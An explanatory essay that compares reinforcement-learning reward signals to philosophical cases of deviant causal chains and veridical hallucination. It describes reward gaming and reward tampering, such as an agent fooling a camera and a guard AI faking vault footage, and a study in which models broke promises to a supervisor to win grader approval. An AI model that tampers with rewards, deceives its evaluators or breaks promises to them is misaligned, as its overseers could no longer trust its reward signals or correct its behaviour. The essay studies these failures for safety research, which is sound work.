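# When a reward signal is right for the right reason: deviant causal chains and tracking conditions

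## What a reward signal is and how it can be right by accident

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a separate process turns the result into a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that behaviour which earned a high reward becomes more frequent. The reward is meant to measure how well things went, and most safety research on rewards concerns wrong ones, where a bad result gets a high number. But a right reward can also be suspect if it came about by luck, or through a chain of events that had little to do with the result it is meant to measure. Philosophers have studied this pattern in other settings. They call it a *deviant causal chain* when the right cause leads to the right effect in the wrong way, as when someone does what they meant to do, but only through a fluke. They have also proposed *tracking conditions*,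 which a belief meets only if it would have followed the facts had the facts been different.

### How reward trains a system

Researchers call the learning system the *agent* and whatever it acts on the *environment*. The *reward function* is the rule that converts information about the environment into a number. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) points out that this rule is typically an ordinary computer program. In the paper's running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there, so two diamonds and one rock give a reward of 1.

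When the agent is a language model, its action is the text it writes. The reward function can be a very short program. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), the model has to find a path through a graph and put its answer in a box, and the program compares the boxed answer with the true path. Many tasks can't be checked this way, so developers collect human ratings and use them to train a second model, the *reward model*, which supplies the reward. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes this method.

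How the number changes the system depends on the algorithm. One widely used method for language models is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, set out its central step. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets a score, its *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

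Suppose three of eight answers are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.375, and each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. The algorithm makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The algorithm uses only the reward, not the result behind it. It also credits the whole answer, including any part that did nothing to earn the reward.

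### Signal, true reward and the ways they come apart

What the system learns therefore depends on the number, which passes through sensors, code or human judgement before reaching it. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the reward a system observes from the reward its designers intend. The *reward signal* is the number the system receives, and the *true reward* is the number it would receive if the signal measured the intended outcome perfectly. In an example from Ward, Everitt and colleagues, a human rater approves a credible-sounding summary that misses the key points, so the reward signal is high although the true reward is low.

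*Reward gaming* is a failure in which the agent exploits a flaw in the reward process without changing the process. DeepMind (2020) describes this as exploiting a loophole in the specification at the expense of the intended outcome. In *reward tampering*, the agent alters the process itself, including its inputs. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, give the example of a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through the right sequence of moves. An agent could in principle use the bug to redefine the score. Anthropic compares tampering to an employee who hacks the payroll system to add a zero to their salary.

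*Wireheading* is an older and looser word for taking control of the signal instead of achieving the goal. It recalls 1950s experiments in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed a button until they forgot to eat. A commenter on *Physics of RL*, a 2026 forum post about how training shapes motivation, distinguishes wireheading from gaming using the example of a health assistant whose reward depends on its user's heart rate, sleep and steps. The assistant would be wireheading if it set its own reward to the maximum, and gaming if it forced the user into endless cardio training, which would really produce the steps.

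The line between tampering and gaming is unclear. In one case that DeepMind counts as gaming, an agent that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the human evaluator. The agent didn't alter the camera or the code, but it interfered with the evidence the evaluator relied on, which looks much like tampering with an input. Everitt and colleagues are not entirely consistent about this. They first exclude gaming from reward tampering, then later call tampering with the reward function's inputs a variety of gaming. What matters here is whether the agent changed something between the outcome and the reward, and formal definitions of tampering are attempts to make that precise.

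### Four versions of a vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that runs the security system of a vault containing a diamond. People watch the vault through a camera. The AI's plans can be too complicated for them to follow, so they judge each plan by its predicted footage. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or interferes with the camera might therefore earn their approval.

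A simpler version is enough to show the problem of luck. A guard AI receives a reward of 1 if the camera shows a diamond in the vault at the end of the night, and 0 otherwise. The designers want the diamond to be safe. Christiano and colleagues outline the first two variants below, and the other two follow the pattern of philosophers' puzzle cases.

| Variant | Diamond | What produces the image | Reward signal | True reward |
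|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | safe | the diamond, in live view | 1 | 1 |
| (b) | stolen | a picture that the AI put before the lens | 1 | 0 |
| (c) | safe | an old picture that a fault keeps on the screen | 1 | 1 |
| (d) | safe | the diamond, in live view, though the AI had a picture ready in case of theft | 1 | 1 |

The signal alone can't distinguish the cases in the table. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* makes the same point with two worlds that produce identical observations, one where the diamond is safe and one where someone has hacked the camera. To tell them apart, someone has to open the vault and look. That check exposes case (b), where a picture is in front of the lens and the signal is 1 but the true reward is 0. The other cases in the table pass.

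Extra cameras would make the trick in (b) harder. Christiano and colleagues consider them sensible but not a satisfying answer, partly because a capable enough planner may find a way around them all, and partly because it is dangerous to need ever more sensors to guard against one's own security system. Checking that the equipment works would not solve the problem either, because the camera in (b) works perfectly and shows what is in front of it, which is a picture.

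The stale picture in (c) is a different problem. No one has tampered with anything, and the signal is correct, but it would have been the same if the pedestal were empty. This makes it a *lucky reward*, one that is correct only by accident. The old picture was presumably of that diamond, so the diamond did help cause the image, but by the wrong route.

Variant (d) is harder to classify. As in (a), light travels from the diamond to the lens and the program issues its 1, and the AI gained nothing from its picture. But if a thief had succeeded, the program would still have issued a 1. If a *genuine reward* is a correct signal produced by the right kind of causal route, then (d) qualifies based on what happened, but it looks doubtful once we consider what would have happened in a theft. People can reasonably disagree about it. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the Alignment Research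 Center later proposed checking whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason.

### Two routes, and why a bad one matters

The influence diagrams of Everitt and colleagues show two kinds of path from an agent's action to its reward. The wanted path runs through the state of the world, as when the agent moves diamonds and their positions determine the reward. The unwanted path runs through the reward function and bypasses the diamonds. Even on the wanted path, luck can play a part in either step, from the action to the diamonds or from the diamonds to the reward.

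The philosophy of action helps with the part of the causal chain from the AI's action to the outcome. Suppose the guard AI sends a command to lock the door against a thief, but the command goes to the wrong device and turns on the sprinklers, which drive the thief away. The diamond is safe, the camera works, and the reward is correct, but the AI succeeded by luck. The part from the outcome to the signal resembles seeing and knowing, so we can ask whether the signal is related to the diamond as sight is to the thing seen, or as knowledge is to the fact known. The stale picture in (c) breaks this second part of the chain, however well the AI guarded the vault.

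Even a correct reward can cause trouble, because training strengthens whatever led to it, and the signal may not match the outcome next time. Soubki and colleagues showed this danger on the first stretch in an experiment. They trained a small language model, with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt carried a hint, such as a remark that another person had suggested option D, but the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hint was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run, and a further run had no hints. They then tested every model on 512 questions with wrong hints, and swapped one wrong hint for another to see whether the answer changed to match.

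In the runs where the hint was right at least half the time, the models ended up following almost every wrong hint. In the other runs, the hint had almost no effect. This makes sense, because with four options a hint that is right a quarter of the time is no better than a guess. Every reward in every run went to a correct answer. Ward and colleagues would call this *misgeneralisation*, in which a system generalises from correct feedback in an unintended way, rather than *reward hacking*, in which the objective itself is flawed.

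The arithmetic behind the result is short. Let *s* be 1 when an answer shows some trait, such as agreeing with the hint, and 0 when it does not, and let *T* be the average of *s* over the model's answers. Let *ω* be an answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Then the change in the trait is

Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. This is a special case of the Price equation from evolutionary biology, for traits that one can read off the answer itself. Causes do not appear in it. A trait spreads when it keeps company with whatever training strengthens, whether or not it did anything to earn the reward.

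While no theft succeeds in variant (d), a guard AI with a spare picture earns exactly what it would earn without one. According to the formula, the habit of keeping a picture therefore won't systematically spread unless it happens to go along with good guarding. Once some thefts succeed, attempts with a picture earn rewards that the others miss, and the habit becomes more common. The rewards were correct before then, so they would have given the designers no warning.

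### Whether reward represents anything

So far we have treated reward as a report that can be accurate or inaccurate. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, rejects this treatment. He opposes a common view close to what Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, call the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as the maximisation of a reward signal. Against this view, Turner claims that systems trained by deep reinforcement learning will mostly not come to value reward for its own sake. He also claims that reward is a mechanism that changes the learner, not an expression of how good an outcome is.

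Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever computations were active at the time, which were about trash. A robot that later works out what the button does has no obvious reason to seize it, because training has never strengthened any computation aimed at the button. Training selects for high reward, and equally for anything that always accompanies high reward, like trash in the can. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive fitness but did not produce creatures that pursue fitness as such. Turner allows that reward can become a system's target, and in 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to one family of algorithms, model-free policy gradient methods.

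Later evidence counts somewhat against the first claim. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note that a model that aims at its grader's approval and a model that aims at the intended goal behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, the researchers fine-tuned copies of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a training run without safety training, on invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leadership prefers honesty, and others learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A copy from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader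 rewards honesty. For an earlier copy, the figures were 40% and 24%.

That is a large shift, and it grew during ordinary training by reward. It does not prove that reward had become the model's final goal, since a model might seek the grader's approval as a means to something else, and the measure does not distinguish the two. *Physics of RL* offers a toy model of when such behaviour should emerge. Under its assumptions, more varied training favours reasoning about the grader, because that skill transfers between tasks. So Turner's first claim may hold for narrow training but hold less well as training becomes more varied.

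His second claim is harder to reject, and it bears on the word "genuine". If reward is only a push, it is odd to ask whether the push was accurate. If the guard AI does exactly the same things with the live view in (a) and the stale picture in (c), the reward is 1 in both cases. The algorithm has no other information, so it makes the same adjustment, and the broken route from diamond to signal makes no difference to the learner that night.

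I think the right response is to concede this and move the demand elsewhere.

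## Cases from action: doing what was intended by the wrong route

The causal route to the guard AI's reward matters because the behaviour that the reward strengthens may not have the same result on later nights. The first part of that route runs from what the AI does to what happens to the diamond. Philosophers of action have studied the same part in people since the 1960s, using cases in which someone's desire causes the outcome they wanted, but they didn't bring it about on purpose.

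### The causal theory and the climber

In 1963 Donald Davidson asked what makes a reason the one for which someone acts, since a person can have a reason to do something but do it for a different reason. *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation* (Barry 2009) describes Al, who wants a tidy lawn and also wants to annoy his neighbour. Al decides that annoying people is an unworthy aim, and mows the lawn to keep it tidy. Either desire would make sense of the mowing, but on Davidson's view only the desire for a tidy lawn caused it. This idea is the core of the *causal theory of action*, which says that a bodily movement is an intentional action if a mental state that gives the agent a reason for the movement also causes it. For Davidson the mental state was a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it, but many later versions use an intention instead.

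Davidson himself gave the most famous counterexample. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire gave him a reason to let go and caused him to let go, but he didn't do it intentionally. Appealing to an intention instead doesn't solve the problem because, as Keil (2007) points out in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, the climber may already have decided to let go when he loses control of his hands. Magill, in *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy*, recalls a similar case from Harry Frankfurt, in which a man at a party is supposed to spill his drink as the signal for a robbery, but his hands tremble when the moment comes and he spills it by accident.

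In other cases the chain goes wrong later. Roderick Chisholm imagined a nephew who wants to kill his uncle, drives recklessly, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. In a case that Davidson credits to Daniel Bennett, a poor marksman shoots at a man and misses, but the noise startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the man to death. Unlike the climber, both men did something on purpose, since the nephew was driving and the marksman pulled a trigger.

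The usual distinction depends on the idea of a *basic action*, such as moving a finger, which we do without doing it by means of another action. In *basic deviance*, the chain goes wrong between the mental state and the basic action, so the agent may not have acted at all. In *consequential deviance*, which John Bishop calls non-basic, it goes wrong between the basic action and its further effects. This can happen inside the agent's body. Keil cites Ralf Stoecker's example of a man who injects himself with a useless remedy for nausea and handles the needle so clumsily that the pain makes him vomit, which cures him. The deviance is consequential, as in the case of the pigs, because the chain goes wrong after the basic action.

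### Attempts to say what the right way is

Davidson added that the mental state must cause the movement "in the right way", and other philosophers have tried to replace those words with a specific condition. One obvious candidate requires the result to come about as the agent planned, which excludes the marksman's case because he planned to kill with a bullet, not a stampede. Jerome Shaffer proposed in 1968 that anyone who brings about an end intentionally must also bring about the means intentionally, and the nephew did not bring about the means intentionally.

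The trouble is that plans leave out nearly every detail of how an action unfolds. If every departure from the plan were deviant, hardly any actions would be intentional. Keil discusses Carl Ginet's example of a footballer who shoots hard at the goal. The keeper slightly deflects the ball, but it still goes in. The footballer scored intentionally, although he hadn't planned on the deflection.

Di Nucci argues in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* that more detailed plans don't solve this. Suppose the marksman plans to kill the victim by hitting them in the chest. The bullet hits the chest, but a bulletproof vest stops it, and the victim falls onto a knife and dies. We could add to the plan that the bullet itself must kill the victim, but then we could invent another accident, and so on until the plan is more detailed than any real person's. Di Nucci also describes a shot that matches the plan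 exactly. Ian fires at Jen, and halfway there an invisible superhero steers the bullet to the spot where Ian was aiming. Without the superhero, it would have missed. According to Di Nucci, Ian didn't kill Jen at all.

Keil adopts a looser test suggested by Christoph Lumer: whether the agent would have gone ahead in the same way if he had known about the complication beforehand. The footballer would have. But a marksman who knew that the pigs would kill his victim might well have fired too, since he would have got what he wanted. The test therefore works better for harmless complications than for lucky ones that bring about the intended result.

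Myles Brand instead required the intention to be the immediate cause of the bodily process, with no event in between, so that an attack of nerves could not intervene. Magill reports Bishop's objection that an intention could still unnerve someone at the last minute, so that the body moves involuntarily in just the way intended. The condition also doesn't exclude the case of the pigs, which appear after the marksman has fired.

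Yashin (2025) gives a more recent counterexample in *Causal Deviance in Brain–Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*, an imagined device that reads a user's brain activity and selects an icon when the user intends to select it. On one occasion, the device would miss the command if the user did not happen to blink. The blink distorts the recording, and the distortion causes the software to identify the command correctly. The intention sets off the process directly, much as Brand requires, and the right icon is selected, but the user has no control over the selection because blinking is not how the device works.

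Christopher Peacocke and Bishop require the movement to depend on the details of the intention, so that if the content of the intention had been different, the movement would have been correspondingly different. David Lewis also used this kind of *counterfactual dependence* to explain seeing. If the climber had meant to let go slowly, or with one hand, his shaking hands would presumably have slipped in the same way.

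Di Nucci doubts that the climber's slip is so unrelated to what he intended. An intention to have a drink after the climb would not have unnerved him, so the content of his intention helps explain why he let go. This is a good reply to Markus Schlosser, who claimed that nervousness breaks the link with content altogether. It is less effective against Peacocke and Bishop, because it shows that the content affected whether the climber slipped, and they are asking whether it affected how he slipped. Yashin objects that if a device has only two commands, such as selecting an icon and deleting it, small changes in the intention make no difference to the result, so the condition would rule out cases in which the user is plainly acting.

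### Guidance instead of causes

Frankfurt thought it was a mistake to define action by what comes before it. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), he argued that a movement is an action if the person is guiding it as it happens, and that a person can guide a movement without doing anything. His example is a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is happy with its speed and direction and never touches the controls, but the car is still under his guidance because he is ready and able to intervene.

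Di Nucci builds on this idea, which explains the standard cases well. The climber has lost control of his hands, and nobody can control a herd of wild pigs. Many causal theorists reply that control is what they are trying to explain. Bishop insisted that a causal analysis must not mention exercises of control, because that would make it circular.

In a different defence, Alfred Mele argued that the driver can be satisfied with the car's motion only if he has some desire or intention about it, and saw no reason not to count that state as a cause of the coasting. Di Nucci answers that the driver may intend only to get home, and let the car roll because coasting doesn't get in the way. To reduce guidance to causes, Mele would have to show that an intention to coast is necessary, but he shows only that the driver might have one. Aguilar (2020), in *The Standard Story of Action and the Problem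 of Agential Guidance*, also finds the standard causal account of guidance inadequate, and argues that an intention's content is of limited use in identifying which action someone is guiding.

If killing someone with a rifle can be intentional, guidance can't mean the ability to correct every stage of the causal chain. As Keil remarks of a related proposal by John Searle, a marksman can do nothing more once the bullet has left the gun.

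### A second agent in the chain

In Peacocke's own hardest case, a neurophysiologist reads a patient's intention from the patient's brain, then decides to stimulate the nerves so that the body makes exactly the intended movement. If the patient had intended a different movement, the neurophysiologist would have produced that one. The movement is therefore fully sensitive to the intention, but Peacocke denied that it was the patient's action. He therefore excluded any causal chain that runs through another person's intentions.

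*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* replies to this whole line of argument. It objects that Peacocke's exclusion is arbitrary, and uses an example of Bishop's to show this. In the example, an assistant holds together the wires that connect some of a patient's nerves. The causal chain runs through the assistant's intentional action, but the patient is clearly the one who moves.

Bishop thought feedback explained the difference. When we move, information about our limbs returns to the brain, and we use it to correct the movement. This information returns to the patient in the case with the assistant, but goes to the neurophysiologist in the other case. Bishop therefore required that any feedback go to the agent's own brain if it goes to anyone's, and he called this the "Final Breakthrough".

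The draft gives two reasons to think it wasn't. First, a neurophysiologist who can carry signals from the patient's brain to the body can also carry them back, and then both brains receive the feedback. Second, feedback can be fake. A patient shown mirrors and false images might try to steer a limb by sight and match their intention only by accident. Bishop could require that the information really come from the movement, but he would then need an account of when information is genuine, which is a problem in the theory of knowledge.

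A second agent is hard to deal with because a person can play the same causal role as a nerve and still be free to do something else. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, looks at what the second agent is trying to achieve. In one of his examples, Maria intends to donate to Oxfam. A neuroscientist named Mary intends that Maria donate to some famine charity or other, and intervenes to make sure she does. Maria gets what she intended, but Mary intervened to guarantee an outcome that Mary herself intended. Buckareff thinks that this undermines Maria's agency, and that it would do so even if Mary had used a programmed device, which would carry out Mary's intentions by proxy.

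By contrast, he compares helpers who have pledged always to serve the agent's goals to a reliable prosthesis. This seems to conflict with Bishop's remark, which he quotes, that the movement remains wholly up to the neurophysiologist even under a general policy of matching the patient's intentions. The two views could be consistent if a pledge is harder to abandon than a policy. But then whether the helper is like a prosthesis depends on what the helper would do if their aims conflicted with the patient's, and we can't learn that from a list of successful movements.

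Aguilar's 2012 answer, as summarised by Yashin, is based on reliability. A movement counts as an action if it came from one of the mechanisms that enable the agent to perform actions of a given type. The assistant's wires would presumably qualify, but a neurophysiologist's decision on a single occasion would not. Joshua Shepherd adds that the path from intention to outcome must give similar results in similar circumstances.

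Yashin favours this approach for machines, but two cases show that we have to decide where the system ends before we can ask whether it is reliable. In the first, an error in the brain-reading device would have lost the user's command, but another error cancels it out and the right command goes through. Yashin treats this as deviant. In the second, the device is nearly perfect, but its designer has attached a module that sometimes swaps the user's commands. A fault makes one swap fail, so the right command goes through. Yashin treats this as an ordinary action, even though it too depended on a malfunction, because the module interferes with the system through which the user acts and is not part of it.

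A reliability condition also seems to accept the case of a neurophysiologist who never fails. And one of Barry's examples suggests that it may exclude real actions. Robyn is so afraid of her cat that she has less than a 5% chance of bringing herself to move it off her keyboard. She decides to do it anyway, and succeeds. Barry uses the case against a rival theory, but it is also a problem for anyone who measures reliability by how often an agent would succeed. A defender could say that fear usually prevents Robyn's movement from starting, but that the mechanism works well once the movement starts. That is plausible, but it makes reliability depend heavily on which circumstances we choose to count.

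### Whether there is a general criterion

Davidson despaired of ever spelling out "the right way". Keil explains that a complete list of conditions ruling out deviance would amount to a strict law that whenever these conditions hold, an intentional action of a certain kind occurs, and Davidson believed that no strict laws connect mental states with physical events. We interpret a person's beliefs and desires as a whole and by standards of what is reasonable, and too many things can interfere with what the person sets out to do.

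Keil's further argument does not depend on Davidson's view of laws. If Flaubert never mentions whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, there is no fact about whether she has one. Plans have similar gaps. The marksman never thought about pigs, so his plan neither included nor excluded them, and the stampede doesn't conflict with any part of it. It doesn't depart from the normal course of nature either, because natural processes have no right or wrong way to go. Similarly, a drug's side effects are just the effects that nobody wanted. Alvin Goldman hoped that neurophysiologists would one day identify the right kind of causation, but Keil replies that someone would first have to tell them which cases were deviant.

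Keil concludes that we can identify deviance only in retrospect, when the marksman can say that he didn't mean to do it like that. His answer has to match the one he would have given beforehand if someone who knew the future had asked him.

Some philosophers think these problems are reason to abandon the causal theory, but Barry replies that its rivals share them. Ginet, for example, held that a person acts for a purpose if they intend the movement they are making to achieve it, whether or not the intention causes anything. Barry imagines Andy, a terrible basketball player who throws the ball wildly and intends that very throw to score. An onlooker laughs so hard that he falls against a switch and turns on a fan, which blows the ball into the hoop. Andy satisfies Ginet's condition, but he didn't score intentionally. The reply works against the rivals, but it doesn't provide the missing criterion.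 Sosa (2015), in *On Metaphysical Analysis*, offers a single solution for action, perception and knowledge. He discusses it alongside his view that knowledge is belief that gets things right through competence rather than luck.

The pessimists' case is strongest against criteria based only on what the agent had in mind beforehand, and weaker against criteria based on how a mechanism works, especially if the mechanism can extend beyond the body, as in Yashin's examples. Designers of a reward process also need to classify only the routes that occur in one system, so they can do without a definition that covers every possible agent.

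### From an AI's action to a rewarded outcome

None of these philosophers writes about reward, so applying their cases to it is an extrapolation. The guard AI case is an example of consequential deviance, since the AI's lock command went to the wrong device and set off the sprinklers, which drove the thief away. Basic deviance is harder to find in an AI because it requires something like an intention at the start of the chain, and it is unclear whether the guard AI has one.

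If the designers rewarded the AI only when events followed their plan, they would lose good solutions they hadn't foreseen. Suppose they expected it to lock the doors, but it worked out that water drives thieves away and deliberately turned on the sprinklers. A plan-matching rule would give it no reward, just as it would not count the footballer's deflected shot as his goal. Lumer's question gives a better result. The designers would have let the AI go ahead if they had known about the sprinklers beforehand, but would have stopped it if they had known about a picture in front of the camera.

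But they would have let the misdirected command go ahead too, because it saved the diamond. Lumer's question separates acceptable routes from unacceptable ones, but not skill from luck. Reliability is a better test of skill, since deliberately turning on the sprinklers should work on many nights, while misdirecting a command should work on very few. Lumer's question also works only if the designers could understand a description of the route, but the original vault problem concerns plans that are too complicated for people to follow.

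Guidance helps with variant (d), where the AI has a picture ready in case of theft but never uses it. Di Nucci considers a version of the superhero case in which Ian's bullet is already on course, so the superhero doesn't need to intervene, and suggests that Ian and the superhero may then both be guiding it. By the same reasoning, the AI partly guides the image on the screen even while the image comes from the real diamond. This would explain why (d) looks doubtful although nothing went wrong that night.

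When people rate an AI's work, a second agent stands between the AI's action and its reward. Applying Peacocke's exclusion here would make every reward from a human rater deviant, which is far too strict. A rater who checks on the diamond and reports what they find is more like the assistant holding the wires, while one who approves whatever looks impressive is more like Mary, whose aims happened to coincide with Maria's. The comparison is imperfect, because the patient was supposed to control the movement, whereas nobody wants the AI to control its own reward. A rater can be free to decide and still do the job properly, provided the verdict would have been different if the outcome had been different.

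This problem remains when a reward model replaces the rater. If Buckareff is right about programmed devices, a model trained on human ratings acts as a proxy for the people who gave them. If they approved whatever looked impressive, the model will tend to score impressive-looking work highly too.

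## Cases from perception: a correct experience that is not seeing

A human rater or a reward model belongs to the second part of the route to a reward, from the outcome to the signal. Philosophers of perception have studied a similar route, from a scene to the viewer's visual experience. They have described cases in which the scene causes a correct experience, but the person still does not see the scene. Such an experience is a *veridical hallucination* ("veridical" means matching the facts).

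### Grice's clock

Grice (1961), in *The Causal Theory of Perception*, proposed that people perceive an object only if it causes their experience. In his example, which *Perception as Controlled Hallucination* retells, a woman has the experience of seeing a clock on a shelf. There is a clock on the shelf, but her experience comes from an apparatus that stimulates her brain, and she would have had the same experience if the shelf had been empty. According to Grice, she doesn't see the clock because it didn't cause her experience.

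In a 1981 paper reprinted in Noë and Thompson's *Vision and Mind* (2002), Paul Snowdon replied that such examples don't prove the theory, only that a matching experience and a nearby object are not enough for seeing. The missing element might be a causal link, but it might be something else. He compares this to marriage. Ann can become a spouse at a ceremony where Bill is present without being married to him. But nobody would conclude that being married to Bill means that Bill caused her to be a spouse, because being a spouse just is being married to someone.

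Snowdon suggests that seeing may be similar. When the woman really sees a clock, the way things look to her may just be the clock's looking that way, not a separate effect the clock produces in her. If the same thing would have gone on without the clock, the clock wasn't what looked that way to her. Snowdon does not claim to have settled the matter, but he accepts Grice's verdict on the example, and he too explains it by what would have happened without the clock. A reward signal is separate from the outcome it reports, so the causal version is easier to apply to reward.

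### Matching by accident

In *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, Lewis (1980) asked what it takes to see at all, rather than to see a particular object. He began with a formula similar to Grice's, that someone sees if and only if the scene before their eyes causes matching visual experience.

For Lewis, an experience matches the scene to the extent that its content is correct, not to the extent that it resembles the scene, since nothing in a brain looks much like a landscape. The content of an experience is roughly the content of the belief it tends to produce. Only beliefs that it would produce in almost everyone count, because Sherlock Holmes would conclude more from the same experience than Watson would.

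This formula already handles some puzzles. Suppose someone hallucinates at random and seems to see a brain floating in the air. By chance it looks just like their own brain, which is causing the hallucination. The brain has caused an experience that matches it, but it is inside the skull and so isn't part of the scene before the eyes. Lewis then made the puzzles harder:

- **The brain before the eyes.** Someone has removed the brain from the skull, stretching the nerves and blood vessels without cutting them, and it now sits in front of its owner's eyes. It still hallucinates at random, and still happens to produce an image of a brain just like itself.
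- **The wizard.** A person is looking at a wizard who is casting a spell. The spell causes a random hallucination, which happens to be of that very wizard casting a spell.
- **The light meter.** A blind person has electrodes in the brain that, when switched on, always produce the experience of a certain sort of landscape. A light meter on the person's head switches them on whenever the scene is brighter than a certain level. By chance the person is facing just such a landscape, and it is bright enough.

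In each case, the scene before the eyes causes a matching experience, so by the formula the person is seeing. Lewis thought it clear that none of these people sees.

### Why a normal mechanism is not the answer

Normally, light from the scene enters the eye, the lens focuses it on the retina, and cells there send signals along the optic nerve to the brain. Nothing like this produces the experience in Lewis's three cases. Grice and others had suggested that seeing requires the standard causal process, which would explain why these people don't see.

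"Standard" is hard to define here. If we define the standard process by listing its steps, people who have never heard of a retina would lack the concept of seeing. If we define it as whatever process is most common, then wearing a light meter would have been a way of seeing if enough people had worn one. Lewis thought philosophers could avoid this dilemma with an idea of Saul Kripke's. The idea is to use a description to pick out the process that actually occurs in us, and then to mean that same process even when we talk about imaginary situations.

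His main objection was that the requirement excludes people who do see. Scientists might discover that a minority of people have visual systems built on different principles, perhaps as different as digital and analogue processing. We wouldn't tell these people that they had never seen anything. Lewis rejected the reply that their process is close enough to the standard one, since we would know to include it only because we already knew that people could see by it. Keil made a similar reply to Goldman's hopes for neurophysiology. *Objects, Seeing, and Object-Seeing* makes a related complaint, that a theory of this sort wrongly leaves it to empirical science to say what seeing is. It proposes instead that to see is to bring about, by looking, a veridical experience of outside things.

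Lewis's other example is a prosthetic eye made of a small television camera, a computer, and electrodes in the brain. The computer turns the camera's input into visual experience that matches the scene. Lewis expected that the blind would see with such devices once engineers had perfected them, even without the standard process.

He admitted that some designs seem more convincing than others. We might prefer a device that has its computer inside the body instead of connected by radio, handles all its inputs uniformly, and has no parts with wills of their own that choose to cooperate. But he thought that these preferences come from wanting the device to resemble a natural eye, and that such resemblance shouldn't matter once we no longer require the standard process. He therefore saw no need to limit how a prosthetic eye works. This is much more permissive than Peacocke's ban on second agents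 in the case of action.

Lewis also rejected the suggestion that a veridical hallucination differs from seeing because its mechanism rarely produces a match. A long run of lucky hallucinations is improbable but possible, and the last would be no closer to seeing than the first. People can also see by a mechanism that almost never works. God might cure a blind man on his deathbed, so that he sees for an instant exactly as others do and then dies. Or a prosthetic eye might have a loose wire that usually flops around, filling the wearer's experience with meaningless splotches, but sometimes touches its contact. The wearer sees while the wire is touching, whether this happens often or only once.

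A record of successes is therefore the wrong evidence, or at least not decisive. Lewis thought the suggestion was nearly right, because it matters whether a match is an isolated case or one of many. But the other cases should be alternatives to the present scene, not events at other times.

### Lewis's condition

In the brain and light meter cases, a different scene would not have caused a correspondingly different experience, so the experience matches only because the scene happens to be the right one. When someone really sees, other scenes would also have caused matching experiences, which lets the person tell scenes apart. Lewis called this a suitable pattern of counterfactual dependence.

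To spell out "suitable", write E(*s*) for the experience that a scene *s* would cause. There must be a large class of alternative scenes, divided into many subclasses so that each scene in the class belongs to exactly one of them, and two things must hold:

1. For every scene *s* in the class, E(*s*) closely matches *s*.
2. For any two scenes *s* and *t* in different subclasses, E(*s*) and E(*t*) are different.

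The first clause alone would be too weak. In the class of all pitch-dark scenes, each scene would cause a correct experience of darkness, but the experience would be the same every time. The second clause excludes this case because seeing is an ability to discriminate. Lewis didn't require every pair of scenes to cause different experiences, since scenes can differ in ways that no one could see. For example, two rooms that differ only in what is inside a closed drawer can belong to the same subclass.

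The light meter fails the test because every bright scene would cause the same landscape experience. That experience closely matches only scenes much like the landscape, and the person could not tell even those apart. A good prosthetic eye passes because it would produce a different, matching experience for each of a huge number of scenes.

Lewis deliberately left the size of the class, the number of subclasses, and the closeness of the match as matters of degree, with no exact thresholds, because seeing is a matter of degree too. Someone with a crude prosthesis that distinguishes only a few shapes would be a borderline case, and so would some people who are partly blind.

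Lewis also considered requiring the present experience to be rich in content. This would explain why we say that no one sees in the dark, even someone whose eyes would work perfectly if a light came on. But we also use sight to find out that it is dark and to distinguish darkness from thick fog. He concluded that "see" is ambiguous, and that we only sometimes require rich content.

The class needn't include every scene, so the condition allows exceptions. A powerful laser beam aimed at someone's eyes would blind them before they had any matching experience, but they can still see when there is no laser. In another example, someone who has to do business with Martians can't stand the sight of them, so a hypnotist makes the person seem to see a nice black cat whenever a Martian is in view. The person sees perfectly well when no Martians are around.

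### The wizard returns

Because of these exceptions, Lewis's condition counts the wizard's victim as seeing. Cliff Landesman pointed this out to Lewis in 1984, and Lewis admitted it in a 1986 postscript, which Noë and Thompson also reprint. The victim's eyes would work normally if the wizard weren't there, so a large class of scenes would cause matching experiences in the usual way. We can leave most wizard scenes out of the class, as we left out Martians. The actual scene isn't one of the failures, because the spell happens to produce a match.

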